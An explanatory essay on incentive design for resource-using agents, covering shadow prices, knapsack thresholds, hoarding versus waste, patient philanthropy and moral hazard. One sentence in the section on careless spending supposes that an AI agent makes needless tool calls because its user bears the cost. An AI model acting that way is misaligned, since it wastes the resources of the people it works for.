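# Incentive design for agents whose costs depend on resource use: avoiding hoarding and wasteful action

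## The problem: when using resources costs the agent something

Incentive design is the part of economics that studies how to set prices, rewards and limits so that an agent does what a principal wants. The agent is the person, organisation or computer program that chooses how to use the resources. The principal is the party the agent acts for, and it sets the agent's incentives. The agent draws on a stock of resources, such as money, staff hours, energy or computing time, and the operational cost of each use is the amount of those resources it consumes.

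An agent that bears a cost when it uses resources can hoard them or use them wastefully. Suppose a school gives a teacher £500 for classroom materials. Every purchase requires a form and an awkward talk with the bursar, so she hoards the money, and her pupils share one textbook between three until July. A colleague with the same £500 wastes it on posters in September and has nothing left when the projector breaks in March.

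Moral cost, as well as money, can hold an agent back. It is the weight an agent gives to the harm its resource use does to others, or to the benefit they lose by it. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, write a person's utility as U = M + W, where W is the effect of an action on the person's wealth and M is its moral payoff. M falls as the action does more harm to others, the social norm against it strengthens, and more people watch. A person whose most profitable option carries a moral cost therefore moves some way towards a less harmful one. Levitt and List offer this as a way to organise evidence and do not claim it is original. Awkwardly, the model implies that an agent may use a resource less freely when someone is watching, even though the resource is no scarcer.

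The benefit that using a resource denies to others is easy to overlook because those people are usually somewhere else. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether medicines are worth their cost to Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It asks its committees to consider what else the money could do, since any recommendation displaces funds that could treat other patients, who are not in the room when the committee decides.

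### The basic rule

Let v be the value of an action to the principal, c the number of units of the resource it uses, and λ the price assigned to one unit, measured on the same scale as v. The agent should take the action when v is greater than λc.

The price λ can have several parts. If a unit costs 1 in money and the agent counts another 0.75 for what others lose, λ is 1.75. But λ must not include costs already subtracted from v. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that managers can go wrong by treating a resource's computed price as the most they should pay for another unit, when the calculation has already subtracted some of that unit's costs. If v is value after the electricity bill, λ should not include electricity.

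Computer scientists study the same choice as the online knapsack problem. As *Time Fairness in Online Knapsack Problems* (2023) sets it out, items with a value and a weight arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must accept or reject each on the spot without overfilling a knapsack of fixed capacity. A standard method accepts an item when its value per unit of weight reaches a threshold. Dividing both sides of v > λc by c gives almost exactly that, with λ as the threshold. (In the knapsack version the threshold may change as the knapsack fills. Here λ stays fixed.)

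### Ten units and five tasks

An agent has 10 units of a resource and can do any of five tasks, but it can't do part of a task. Leftover units are worth nothing, so the only reason to withhold a unit from one task is to use it on another.

| Task | Value v | Cost c | Value per unit | Charge at λ = 1.75 | Charge at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8.75 | 20 |
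| C | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 7 | 16 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.25 | 12 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 |

At λ = 4 every charge exceeds the value of its task. The agent does nothing and ends the day with 10 useless units.

At λ = 0, the agent does every task it has enough resources left to do. *The Competitive Ratio of Threshold Policies for Online Unit-density Knapsack Problems* (2019) calls this policy greedy. If the tasks arrive in the order E, D, C, B, A, the agent does E, D and C, using 9 units for a total value of 10. It then has one unit left, which is not enough for B or A.

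At λ = 1.75, only A and B are worth their charge. Together they use 9 units and are worth 22, the highest value possible within the limit. The next-best combination within the limit is A, C and E, worth 19.

Prices in between behave less smoothly than one might expect. With the tasks still arriving from E to A, and each row including its lower price but not its upper one, the outcomes are:

| Price λ | Tasks done | Units used | Total value |
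|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | E, D, C | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | D, C | 7 | 9 |
| 1 to 1.5 | C, B | 9 | 16 |
| 1.5 to 2 | B, A | 9 | 22 |
| 2 to 3 | A | 4 | 12 |
| 3 or more | none | 0 | 0 |

A small price is worse than no price here. At λ = 0.8 the agent turns down E but still accepts D and C, which leaves 3 units, too few for either of the good tasks. The greedy agent would also earn 22 if A and B happened to come first, but at λ = 1.75 the agent earns 22 in any order.

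### The shadow price

The shadow price is the λ that makes the rule use the stock well. In the example, any price from 1.5 up to but not including 2 works.

Textbooks usually express the same idea as a gain, the value one more unit would add if the agent used it as well as possible. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Shadow price* defines the term as the marginal opportunity cost of using a resource, or the benefit lost when the resource can't go to its next best purpose. *Opportunity costs in health care* (Sampson, Leech and Garcia-Lorenzo, 2023) describes how health economists compare treatments to books on a full shelf, where the opportunity cost of a new book is the best book that no longer fits.

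The two definitions agree if tasks can be done in part. With A and B done and one unit left over, the agent would do a quarter of C and earn 1.5. The definitions disagree when tasks are all-or-nothing. An eleventh unit would then make room only for E, which adds 1, but at a price of 1 the agent would also accept C, which can crowd out A. For all-or-nothing tasks, the right price is the one that sorts them correctly.

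*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) explains why a single number can do the sorting. Suppose a plan maximizes value minus λ times units used. Any rival plan that uses no more units is charged no more. If the rival also had a higher value, this difference would be larger for the rival, which contradicts the assumption that the first plan maximizes it. So the first plan has the highest value of any plan that uses no more units than it does. The proof needs no assumption about how value varies with use.

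The guarantee covers the amount the plan uses, which may not be the amount the agent has. In the example, it shows that A and B are the best use of 9 units, but showing that no plan does better with 10 requires a separate check.

There may also be no price that leads the agent to the best choice. With a stock of 8, the best choice is A and C, worth 18. But any price low enough to admit C also admits B, which has a higher value per unit than C. If B comes first, it takes 5 units and leaves too few for A or C, so the agent ends up with 10. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* gives the exact condition for all-or-nothing choices: a price can pick out the best combination only if that combination is an extreme point, roughly a corner, of the set of possibilities, and the combination of A and C is not one.

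Everett thought his method worked surprisingly often. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, were less optimistic. They wrote that for many practical problems no such price exists, though one may come close enough to be useful. They also point out that letting the agent randomise can get around this. An agent that does A alone a fifth of the time, and both A and B the rest of the time, on average uses 8 units and earns 20. This helps only if the limit applies to the average, since the agent would use 9 units on most days.

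### Hoarding, waste and prudent saving

Once we put a value on unused units, we can say exactly what the two teachers did wrong. Let V(b) be the most value an agent holding b units can expect from later tasks, given what it knows now. Taking a task that is worth v and uses c units yields v + V(b − c), and declining it yields V(b).

An agent hoards when it holds resources that would do more good now than it can expect from any later use. It declines even though v + V(b − c) > V(b). An agent acts wastefully when it spends resources on something worth less than their best other use, which may be keeping them for later. It accepts even though v + V(b − c) < V(b).

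These definitions let us trace a loss to particular choices. For the greedy agent, accepting E cut the best total it could have attained, had it known which tasks were coming, from 22 to 19. Accepting D cut it to 16, and accepting C cut it to 10. The agent that faced a price of 4 was correct to turn down E, D and C, so it was not hoarding when it stayed idle then. Its whole loss came from refusing B, which lowered the best attainable total by 10, and then A, which lowered it by 12.

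An agent that waits is not always hoarding. Suppose one unit can earn 6 today, or tomorrow 10 with probability 0.7 and 2 otherwise. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average, so waiting is right. Three times in ten the agent will end up with only 2, but the choice was still prudent saving, because the test applies to what the agent knew when it chose. Waiting is the better choice when the probability of earning 10 is above one half. If the agent believes it is 0.7 and the principal believes it is 0.4, the principal values waiting at 5.2 and sees hoarding where the agent sees prudence. Watching the agent's behaviour won't settle this disagreement, so they have to compare forecasts.

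An agent's motives don't settle whether it is hoarding either. *Liquidity hoarding* (Gale and Yorulmazer, 2013) models banks that hold on to cash because they may need it later, when raising it would be expensive, and because they may get the chance to buy assets cheaply from other banks in trouble. The same cash serves both purposes. Both look like ordinary foresight, yet the market outcome in the model is inefficient, with too little cash in the system and too much of it idle. Holding the idle cash makes sense for each bank and counts as hoarding only if V includes the gains to everyone, so a claim that an agent hoards has to specify whose gains V counts.

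In everyday speech, hoarding also means gathering too much in the first place. *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (United States Code, 2018), for example, bars people from accumulating such materials beyond the reasonable demands of business, personal or home consumption, or for resale above market prices. Someone who buys twenty bags of flour to bake one loaf has gathered more than the task needs, which is wasteful action if the money or the flour had a better use. Here, hoarding means only withholding, as when someone has a bag of flour but won't bake while the family goes hungry. The difference matters for remedies, because a limit on purchases won't get the loaf baked, and a charge for each bag used gives the person with twenty bags a reason to keep them unused.

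An agent can also be thrifty in one respect and wasteful in another. *Do the Standards of Rationality Depend on Resource Context?* (Eric Sampson, 2022) discusses an experiment in which people played a video game that involved firing blueberries at targets. Researchers gave some players fewer shots than others and let some borrow shots from later rounds. Players with few shots used each one more effectively, starting with the first, but they also borrowed more, often in ways that hurt their chances of winning. Efficiency per shot would have been a poor guide to how well they used their whole stock. Sampson adds that we can judge such choices irrational without blaming the people who make them under pressure. The same applies to hoarding and waste as defined here.

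### What a good design must do

A good design makes the agent act when action is worth its cost and hold back when it isn't. Achieving only one of these goals is easy. As the example shows, a high enough price ends waste and a price of zero ends most hoarding, but each sacrifices the other goal. The design should also work when the designer does not know the right price, as is usually the case.

NICE shows how far off a price can be even after experts have spent years estimating it. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year of perfect health, and compares a medicine's extra cost per QALY with a threshold. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* writes the test as βΔE − ΔC > 0, where ΔE is the extra health, ΔC the extra cost and β the threshold. This is the basic rule with β as the inverse of λ. Since β is in pounds per QALY and λ is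 in QALYs per pound, a higher threshold means a lower price on money.

In April 2026, following a government decision, NICE (2026) raised its standard threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) estimates that producing one more QALY in the NHS costs about £13,000. At that rate, a million pounds buys about 77 QALYs elsewhere in the service, but a medicine needs to yield only 29 to 40 QALYs per extra million pounds to meet the new thresholds. A medicine that yields 30 QALYs for an extra million pounds would have missed the old range but can now pass, for a net loss of about 47 QALYs.

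The £13,000 figure is uncertain. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* traces an estimate of £12,936 to spending in 2008/09, and notes that the health department uses £15,000 in its impact assessments. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues also cite a projection that an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to a loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs, or roughly £8,300 per QALY. These figures differ, but all are well below the threshold, so the direction of the error seems much more certain than its size.

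Part of the dispute, however, is over v. NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, defends the change by arguing that government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends, and says the change is also meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues call the claimed economic benefits largely unsubstantiated. Even if the benefits are real, a lower price on money is a blunt way to pursue them, since it favours every costly medicine whether or not it brings investment to Britain.

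Better estimates would help NICE, but any rule's guarantees are limited when the agent knows nothing about future tasks. For example, a task worth 1 could require the entire stock. The agent may accept it and then have nothing left for a task worth 1,000 a minute later, or decline it and never be offered another. *Time Fairness in Online Knapsack Problems* notes that without some assumptions about the items, the gap between an online algorithm and a planner who sees the whole sequence in advance has no upper bound. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore needs some facts about the tasks, such as their highest and lowest possible value per unit of resource.

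## Why an agent hoards instead of acting

An agent can leave its resources idle even when it isn't afraid of running out. It may intend to use them but decide each time that using them later would do more good. Or it may count the harm its actions do and overlook the good, so that doing nothing always seems best. These mistakes need different remedies. A deadline would push the first agent to act, but the second would still prefer to do nothing when the deadline came.

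### Always better later

Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) describes a foundation with $100 million to spend on an incurable disease, where giving one patient a year free of symptoms always costs $100. The foundation could pay for a million patient-years today. If its money grows at 5% a year, it could instead pay for 1.6 million in ten years or 11.5 million in fifty. Waiting lets it pay for more treatment, so it has a reason to wait even without a specific future need, such as the bad winter for which a hospital keeps a reserve.

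Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, presents this as a dilemma for altruists who want to do the most good, because their options get better without end and so none is best. Clark (2012), in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, credits Landesman with noticing the problem first. In Clark's version, the trust's money will go to fighting famine and poverty, the fund grows somewhat faster than those problems do, and the world lasts forever.

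The problem rests on four premises:

1. The fund grows faster than the cost of doing a given amount of good.
2. Good done later counts as much as good done now.
3. The fund is sure to survive, and there will always be people who need help.
4. The agent gives on a date only if no later date would do more good.

The first three imply that acting next year is always better than acting this year, so no date is best. An agent that obeys the fourth therefore waits forever, and the patients get no treatment.

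The fourth premise looks like the one to drop. When every option has a better one, an agent that accepts only the best option will never accept any. A donor who gives 163 in year 10 could have given more, but still gave 163 more than a donor who never gave. The premise sounds sensible because most choices do have a best option, and a sensible agent takes it.

The test that separates hoarding from prudent saving doesn't help either, because it compares using a resource now with the maximum the agent can expect from it later, and here there is no maximum. The agent can refuse to use the resource every year and appear to be saving prudently each time, even though it never achieves anything.

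### Saving without discounting

Giving away a fixed share every year doesn't solve the problem, because there is no best share, just as there was no best date. Suppose two funds each start with 100. One gives away 2% of its holdings each year and the other gives 1%, with the rest growing at 5%. The 2% fund gives more at first, but the 1% fund keeps more invested, and after about 95 years its total giving is permanently higher. A fund that gave 0.5% would eventually pass them both, but one that gave 0% would never give anything.

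Economists who study how much a society should save compare plans this way because total benefit over endless time is often infinite. One plan overtakes another if its running total is ahead from some date onwards. *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* (2016) traces a negative result to David Gale's work of 1967. For a standard class of models without discounting, economists can't prove in general that a best plan exists under the overtaking test if more than one stock of capital supports the highest consumption a society can keep up year after year. Such a stock is said to satisfy the "golden rule".

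A cake that never spoils or grows illustrates the problem. No cake can support a fixed daily helping forever, so sustainable consumption is zero for every size of cake, and the golden-rule stock is not unique. Suppose the benefit of eating is the square root of the amount eaten in a day. Eating a cake of size 1 in one day yields a benefit of 1. Spreading it evenly over 4 days yields 4 × √(1/4) = 2, and over 100 days it yields 10. Each longer plan is better, but spreading the cake evenly over infinitely many days leaves nothing to eat on any day. The charitable fund has a different problem. It has no golden-rule stock, because a larger fund always supports more giving.

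A unique golden-rule stock doesn't guarantee a best plan either, meaning one that overtakes all the others. William Brock proved in 1970 that it does guarantee a plan that no other plan overtakes, but he also gave an example in which no plan is best.

Saving too much is wasteful when returns shrink as capital accumulates. The Phelps–Koopmans theorem shows that an economy that keeps its capital above the golden-rule level forever could consume more at some date without consuming less at any other. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* quotes the economist Tapan Mitra's observation that this kind of inefficiency comes from spending an infinite time above the golden rule. A fund that earns 5% whatever its size never reaches the golden-rule level, so the theorem gives its managers no reason to stop saving.

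### When waiting stops paying

The first three premises are all open to doubt, and relaxing them gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Let r be the fund's yearly return, q the chance of losing the whole fund in any year, k the yearly rise in the cost of doing good, and d the rate at which the agent discounts later good. Waiting one more year does more expected good when

(1 + r)(1 − q) > (1 + k)(1 + d).

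The table shows the expected good from waiting 50 years to give, on a scale where giving now scores 100. These figures are for a constant cost of doing good.

| Return r | Yearly risk q | Discount rate d | Good done by waiting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 1,147 |
| 5% | 4% | 0 | 149 |
| 5% | 6% | 0 | 52 |
| 5% | 0 | 4% | 161 |
| 5% | 0 | 6% | 62 |

The fund should give now if the risk or the discount rate is 6%, but wait if it is 4%. Since the same comparison holds every year, at 4% it should wait forever. Discounting on its own therefore prevents hoarding only if the rate is at least as high as the fund's growth rate, and in that case the fund should give everything away at once.

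Discounting good merely because it comes later is also hard to justify, since a headache next year hurts as much as one today. Philosophical objections of this kind go back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. An agent that discounts at 6% a year to avoid waiting forever must also value relieving one person today above relieving 18 people in fifty years.

A yearly risk of losing the fund is easier to defend, because funds do fail. Even at 4% a year, the fund has only a 13% chance of lasting 50 years and about 1 chance in 3,500 of lasting 200. But expected good still rises every year, because the rare fund that survives grows so large. An agent that maximizes expected good therefore keeps waiting until it loses everything, which is certain to happen eventually.

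The fund has a sensible date to stop waiting and give if the rates change over time. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, it passes the break-even level of about 4.8% after 28 years, and the fund should give then. The fund also has such a date if the return falls or the best opportunities become scarcer.

### The case for patient giving

Some donors take the argument for waiting as practical advice. The reference entry *Patient altruism* defines patient philanthropy as the view that altruists should invest their money and donate it later, and patient altruism as a broader view that also covers other resources. The economics researcher Philip Trammell originated the idea. Donors can pay into a Patient Philanthropy Fund run by the charity Founders Pledge.

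*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* estimates how much more good a donor can do by waiting. It assumes that benefit rises with the logarithm of consumption, so an extra £100 does half as much good for someone twice as rich. A gift of fixed size therefore does less good as poor people's incomes grow, but waiting does more good overall if investments grow faster than those incomes. After inflation, the income threshold for the poorest tenth of the world's population grew by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years, while shares worldwide returned about 5.2% a year over the past 125 years. At those rates, a small gift does about 2.5% more good for each year of delay, or about 3.5 times as much after 50 years.

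That margin is small. A reader of the article proposed treating a 1% yearly risk of losing the money as a cut in the return from 5.2% to 4.2%. By the same reasoning, a yearly risk of about 2.5% would eliminate the advantage. That much risk doesn't seem outlandish for a foundation that has to survive wars, lawsuits and bad trustees for a century.

The logarithm also matters. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, sometimes assumes that the benefit of extra income falls off more steeply. When the article's model was reworked this way in reply to comments, it had a best date for spending. Under the steeper assumption, there is a limit to how much good a gift of any size can do, and the limit falls as the recipients get richer. Growth in the fund helps until the gift is large compared with their incomes, and after that the falling limit matters more. The best date can still be far off. With GiveWell's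 figure and the growth rates above, a fund worth 1% of its recipients' yearly income would do the most good if it were held for about 180 years and then spent in a single year. A fund worth 10% would be held for about 87 years.

The model covers cash gifts, but opportunities better than cash may be fully funded sooner. If other donors fully fund the best health charities within five years, a donor who waits will miss the chance to support them. The author answers that GiveWell's list of charities that clearly beat cash grew from three in 2015 to seven in 2018, though three years is a short period from which to predict a century.

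Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, describes a case where waiting to donate saves fewer lives. A donor with $10 billion can save at least 1,818,000 lives today at up to $5,500 each. Invested at 7% for a century, the money would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save only 1,157,000. Bouchard admits that this depends heavily on guesses about growth. Waiting would save more lives if the future cost per life were below about $4.8 million.

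Bouchard's other argument is based on what the recipients would want. If the donor gives poor people the money now, they can buy the same shares and own the same $8.68 trillion in a century. They can also spend some of it on food or medicine if they prefer, so it is hard to see what the foundation adds by holding the money for them.

Trammell replied that his case depends on this very point. People tend to favour the present over the future and to care less about their descendants than about themselves, so they will save less than would be best for the whole line of descendants. A donor who cares about all of them equally should be more patient than the recipients. He added that his argument implies only that some future time is probably better for giving than now, not that donors should wait exactly 100 years. This holds until patient donors already control a large share of the funding for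 those people.

This answers the objection only for a donor willing to overrule the recipients. It also makes the case for patient giving much more modest than the endless-waiting argument, since the case for waiting weakens as patient money accumulates. Bouchard also objects, mainly on political grounds, that foundations growing as fast as the simple calculations suggest would gain enormous power and that governments would almost certainly outlaw them. Trammell thinks these objections probably don't outweigh his central point but allows that they might.

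I would expect neither side to win this argument in general, because plausible inputs reverse the answer.

In Bouchard's example, the average return is 7% a year and the cost per life rises by about 7.5% a year, so the choice between acting now and waiting depends on a difference of about half a percentage point.

### The philanthropist's paradox

Philosophically minded donors call the problem of endless waiting the philanthropist's paradox. If the world has a known end, the paradox has a strange answer, which is to give on the last date when there are still people to help.

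A version of the paradox is worse for donors who care only about people alive at the time of the choice. Suppose such a donor's money doubles every 50 years. After 200 years it could do 16 times as much good, but everyone the donor cares about today will be dead, so by today's standard the gift would be worthless. The donor might therefore plan to give after 50 years, when many of those people are still alive. But by then the donor will also care about a new generation, and the argument for waiting another 50 years will be as strong as it was at the start, so the donor keeps waiting and the money never helps anyone they cared about at the start.

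This donor can foresee the whole sequence. A legal commitment to give after 50 years would prevent it, but the donor would resent the commitment when the date arrived. A donor who values everyone's happiness equally, whenever they live, at least approves of the eventual gift.

### Binding the agent to a date

In a puzzle that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Each evening God repeats the offer, and each time the man accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell and never collects his reward. They argue that he errs by judging each offer alone, without asking which later offers he will accept. They cite Landesman's trust as a realistic variant of such puzzles.

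An agent that runs a charitable fund can avoid that mistake and still be unable to keep to any date for giving. If it expects never to give, it should give now, since 100 is better than nothing. Suppose it plans to give in year 30 instead. In year 30, giving makes sense only if the agent would otherwise never give. But in year 31, an agent that expected never to give would give at once. So in year 30 it can count on a later gift, and it waits. The same reasoning applies to any other date it picks.

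Arntzenius and colleagues describe a harder case. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat any finite number safely, but if she eats infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking the next one, because a single piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. They conclude that if she can't commit herself in advance, and is sure that her current choice won't influence later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. On their view, she suffers because she can't bind herself, even though none of her choices is irrational.

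They make this easier to accept by having an endless series of advisers decide for Eve, each in a separate cubicle and each responsible for one piece. Every adviser cares only about Eve's interests, yet together they get her expelled. A trust run by successive boards of trustees has a similar problem, since each board can leave the giving to later ones.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of standard decision theory, which excuses a decision rule when it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that excusing the rule has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory. A principal who designs incentives doesn't need to settle this question, because a deadline set from outside works whether or not the agent's reasoning was at fault.

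A deadline still needs a date, and there is no best date. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to choosing how many years to live when God will grant any finite number. If each extra year adds less value, so that the total approaches a ceiling, any very large number of years comes close to it. If the value has no ceiling, they think we can only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two.

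Clark recommends satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best, though he doesn't advise taking the first such option. Since the trust grows faster than famine and poverty, it will one day hold enough to end them, and he thinks this is a defensible time to stop saving. If ending them would cost 100 times what the trust now holds, and that cost grows at 3% a year while the trust grows at 5%, this would take about 240 years. Many generations would go hungry in the meantime, so an earlier date seems at least as defensible.

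In practice, the law both limits and encourages hoarding. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, describes a rule that limits how long a trust's founder can direct the trustees to accumulate income. But Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, argues that American tax law strongly encourages foundations to save, even when current needs are great. Donors can deduct their gifts and the foundation's earnings are tax-free, so the subsidy grows the longer the money stays unspent.

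Donors can set an end date, as the philanthropist Julius Rosenwald urged in 1929 when he argued against perpetual foundations. Brody (2004) warns that an end date can be hard to enforce, and cites an Illinois case over an $11 million family foundation as one in which the donor's intentions did not prevail. A binding date therefore needs someone with the power and the motive to enforce it after the donor is gone.

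Binding an agent also prevents it from responding to what it learns. *Assessing the Perpetual Charitable Trust* (Pendergraft, 2021) discusses a small boarding school for low-income pupils whose $12 billion endowment is held in a trust that still follows its founder's wishes. Some people ask whether the money could meet more urgent needs. Lam (2019) goes further and argues that there is no principled case for a dead person's right to control wealth. A rule that forces spending by a certain date but lets living trustees choose the purpose avoids much of this difficulty.

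### Counting harm but not lost benefit

An agent can also hoard because it counts the harm from using a resource but not the harm from letting it go to waste. For example, a nurse with one dose of a medicine might count giving it to her current patient as a harm to the next one, who then can't have it. If she leaves it in the fridge until it expires, neither patient gets it, but she counts no harm because she hasn't done anything.

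Let C(a) be the full cost of an action a, including any harm to others, and let B(a) be the benefit it brings. A one-sided agent gives each action the score

S(a) = −C(a).

Here the zero point is the inaction baseline, the outcome if the agent does nothing. Inaction incurs no cost, so it scores zero, the highest possible score. Every costly action scores below zero, however much good it does.

The remedy is to charge the agent for benefit it could have brought and didn't. Let B* be the greatest benefit it could achieve with the resources it has. The score becomes

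S(a) = −C(a) − [B* − B(a)].

The term in brackets is the forgone benefit, and doing nothing now scores −B*. Since B* is the same for every action, the agent ranks actions by B(a) − C(a) and acts whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, which is the basic rule v > λc.

Suppose a charity's driver can deliver medicine to a village. The trip brings a benefit of 10 and costs 3 in fuel, wear and fumes. Under one-sided accounting, which counts only the costs of acting, going scores −3 and staying scores 0, so the driver stays. If the score also counts forgone benefit, staying scores −10 and going still scores −3, so the driver goes. If the trip would bring a benefit of only 2, staying scores −2 and going scores −3, so the driver rightly stays.

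A designer can easily overcorrect for hoarding and cause waste. Suppose the driver already earns credit for the benefit of each trip, and the charity adds a penalty for benefit forgone. This counts the same benefit twice. For the trip worth 2, going now scores 2 − 3 = −1 and staying scores −2, so the driver makes a trip that costs more than it is worth.

B* should also include only what the agent could achieve. In the example with 10 units, the five tasks are worth 32 in total, but the best plan within the limit is worth 22. Setting B* to 32 wouldn't change which plan ranks highest, but it would leave even a perfect agent with a shortfall of 10. For the same reason, if someone else will certainly deliver the medicine, the driver forgoes nothing by staying at home.

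### Undervaluing help and overestimating its cost

Few people ignore forgone benefits completely. In *Explaining Inaction in the Face of Extreme Poverty*, Gabriel (2016) asks why affluent people give so little when most of them say every human life matters. One reason he considers is that they doubt giving would help. In a British survey, 57% agreed that corruption in poor countries makes donating pointless, and 53% that most financial aid is wasted.

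He also thinks people overestimate how much happiness they would lose by giving. They believe possessions matter more to their happiness than they do, and that they live closer to real need than they do. They picture the money they would lose and forget how quickly they would adjust. Suppose a gift would do 10 units of good and take 3 from the donor. A donor who weighs both, but thinks half of all aid is wasted and expects to lose twice as much as they would, compares a good of 5 with a loss of 6 and keeps the money.

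Gabriel doubts that correcting mistaken beliefs would be enough to get people to give. People who cite corruption as a reason not to give seldom take much interest in evidence against it, which suggests that some of them use the belief to excuse a decision they have already made. However, one study found that each extra point of trust in aid organisations, on a four-point scale, was associated with a 57% increase in the likelihood of supporting more aid. This is a correlation, and it is easier to support aid than to pay for it. Gabriel concludes that false beliefs, partiality towards oneself and errors of reasoning all contribute.

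### Doing harm, allowing harm, and asking too much

Many people would defend treating harm and lost benefit differently. Pushing a stranger into a river seems worse than failing to throw a rope to someone who fell in. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, perhaps a lost benefit should count for less than a harm.

The formula can accommodate this by giving forgone benefit a weight w between 0 and 1, so that the agent acts when wB(a) > C(a). At w = 1/2, an action's benefit must be more than twice its cost. The driver's first trip, with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, passes at any weight above 0.3. One-sided accounting is the extreme case where w = 0, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't justify going that far. Strictly, the extra relative weight this gives to costs should apply only to the harm in C(a), and not to expenses such as fuel, which are no more serious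 because the driver caused them.

Some moral views forbid certain harms no matter how much good would follow. An agent that holds such a view should rule out actions that cause those harms and then compare the rest. It still has no reason to forgo harmless uses of its resources.

An agent that withholds resources it holds for others may also be doing more than allowing harm. A passer-by with no rope has done nothing to a drowning man, but a lifeguard who keeps the only rope in a locked hut has taken on a duty to help and is preventing others from helping. Trustees and budget holders are more like the lifeguard.

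The other objection is that counting every forgone benefit against someone makes morality too demanding. Someone with £100 to spare could almost always do more good by giving it away, and the same goes for the next £100. Without some limit, they would have to keep giving until giving another pound hurt them as much as it helped someone else, which would leave little room for children, friends or a piano.

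One reply is to let people give extra weight to their own losses. If a woman may count a loss to herself as 20 times as heavy as the same loss to a stranger, she must still make a gift that does 50 times as much good as she loses by it, but not one that does 10 times as much. Another is to cap the total she must give, say at a tenth of her income. Both limits protect her from having to give everything away, but still require her to give something when she could do great good at little loss to herself. Gabriel notes that most people fall short of what even minimal accounts of morality require.

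The objection also depends on whose resources are at stake. It protects people from having to sacrifice their own lives and projects. A foundation's trustees give up nothing of their own when they spend its money on its purpose, so they can't object that morality is too demanding. Their staff can still raise the objection if spending the money well would mean working every weekend.

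## Why an agent spends carelessly or gambles what is left

A careless spender counts the whole benefit of an action but only part of its cost, because someone else bears the rest. This is nearly the opposite of the mistake made by the one-sided agent in the last section, which counts the cost and ignores the benefit.

Suppose four agents share the 10 units of the opening example. Whoever does a task keeps its full value, but all four split the charge equally. The right price is still 1.75 per unit, but each agent pays only a quarter of that, about 0.44. Every task is worth at least 0.5 per unit, so all five tasks now look worth doing. If the tasks arrive in the order E to A, the agents earn 10 instead of 22, as the greedy agent did.

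Each agent has calculated correctly. The one that does E gains 1 and pays 0.875, while the other three pay a total of 2.625 and gain nothing. Charging each agent in full for its own use would fix this. Raising the shared price to 7 would also fix it, since each agent's quarter would then be 1.75, but this second fix works only while exactly four agents split the cost.

An AI agent may make needless tool calls (requests to outside services, such as a web search) for the same reason if its user pays for them.

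### Moral hazard

Economists call the general problem moral hazard, and insurance is the standard case. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) describes moral hazard as people's tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the cost if they are unlucky.

Suppose a phone costs £400 to replace and has a 20% chance of breaking this year, and a £30 case would halve that chance. An uninsured owner expects the case to save him £40, so he buys it, but an insured owner who pays only the first £50 of any claim expects to save £5 and goes without. If 1,000 insured owners do this, they save £30,000 on cases, but 100 more phones break and cost £40,000 to replace. The owners also bear the insurer's share of that cost, because it adds £35 to each premium.

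If owners had to pay the first £300 of a claim, the case would again be worth buying, but the policy would cover only £100 of the loss. Making people bear the full cost of their choices removes both the moral hazard and the insurance.

Braynen points out that people naturally take less care when less is at stake, just as they handle a sturdy object less carefully than a fragile one. The extra risk may even be good. If poor families let their children play school sports only when the children have medical insurance, and every child is entitled to play, then justice may require the moral hazard. But he argues that passing a cost to someone else always needs a moral justification, even if a good one is available. In terms of the basic rule, an agent that gave full weight to what the others pay would act on a price of 1.75, even though its own bill was 0.44.

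People don't always become careless when they have insurance. Braynen cites the RAND Corporation's Health Insurance Experiment, in which making people pay more of their own medical costs didn't change their rates of smoking or obesity. A smoker with free treatment still gets ill, so insurance removes only part of the harm of smoking. When only money is at stake, as with a budget, an agent has less reason to be careful.

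### Expecting a rescue

An agent that has to pay its own bills may still spend carelessly if it expects someone to step in when it can't pay. *The Soft Budget Constraint*, by the economist János Kornai (1986), describes firms that overspend because another institution, typically the state, will cover the excess. The help may come as a subsidy, a tax exemption or a cheap loan. The more likely a firm thinks this help is, the softer its budget constraint and the less it responds to prices.

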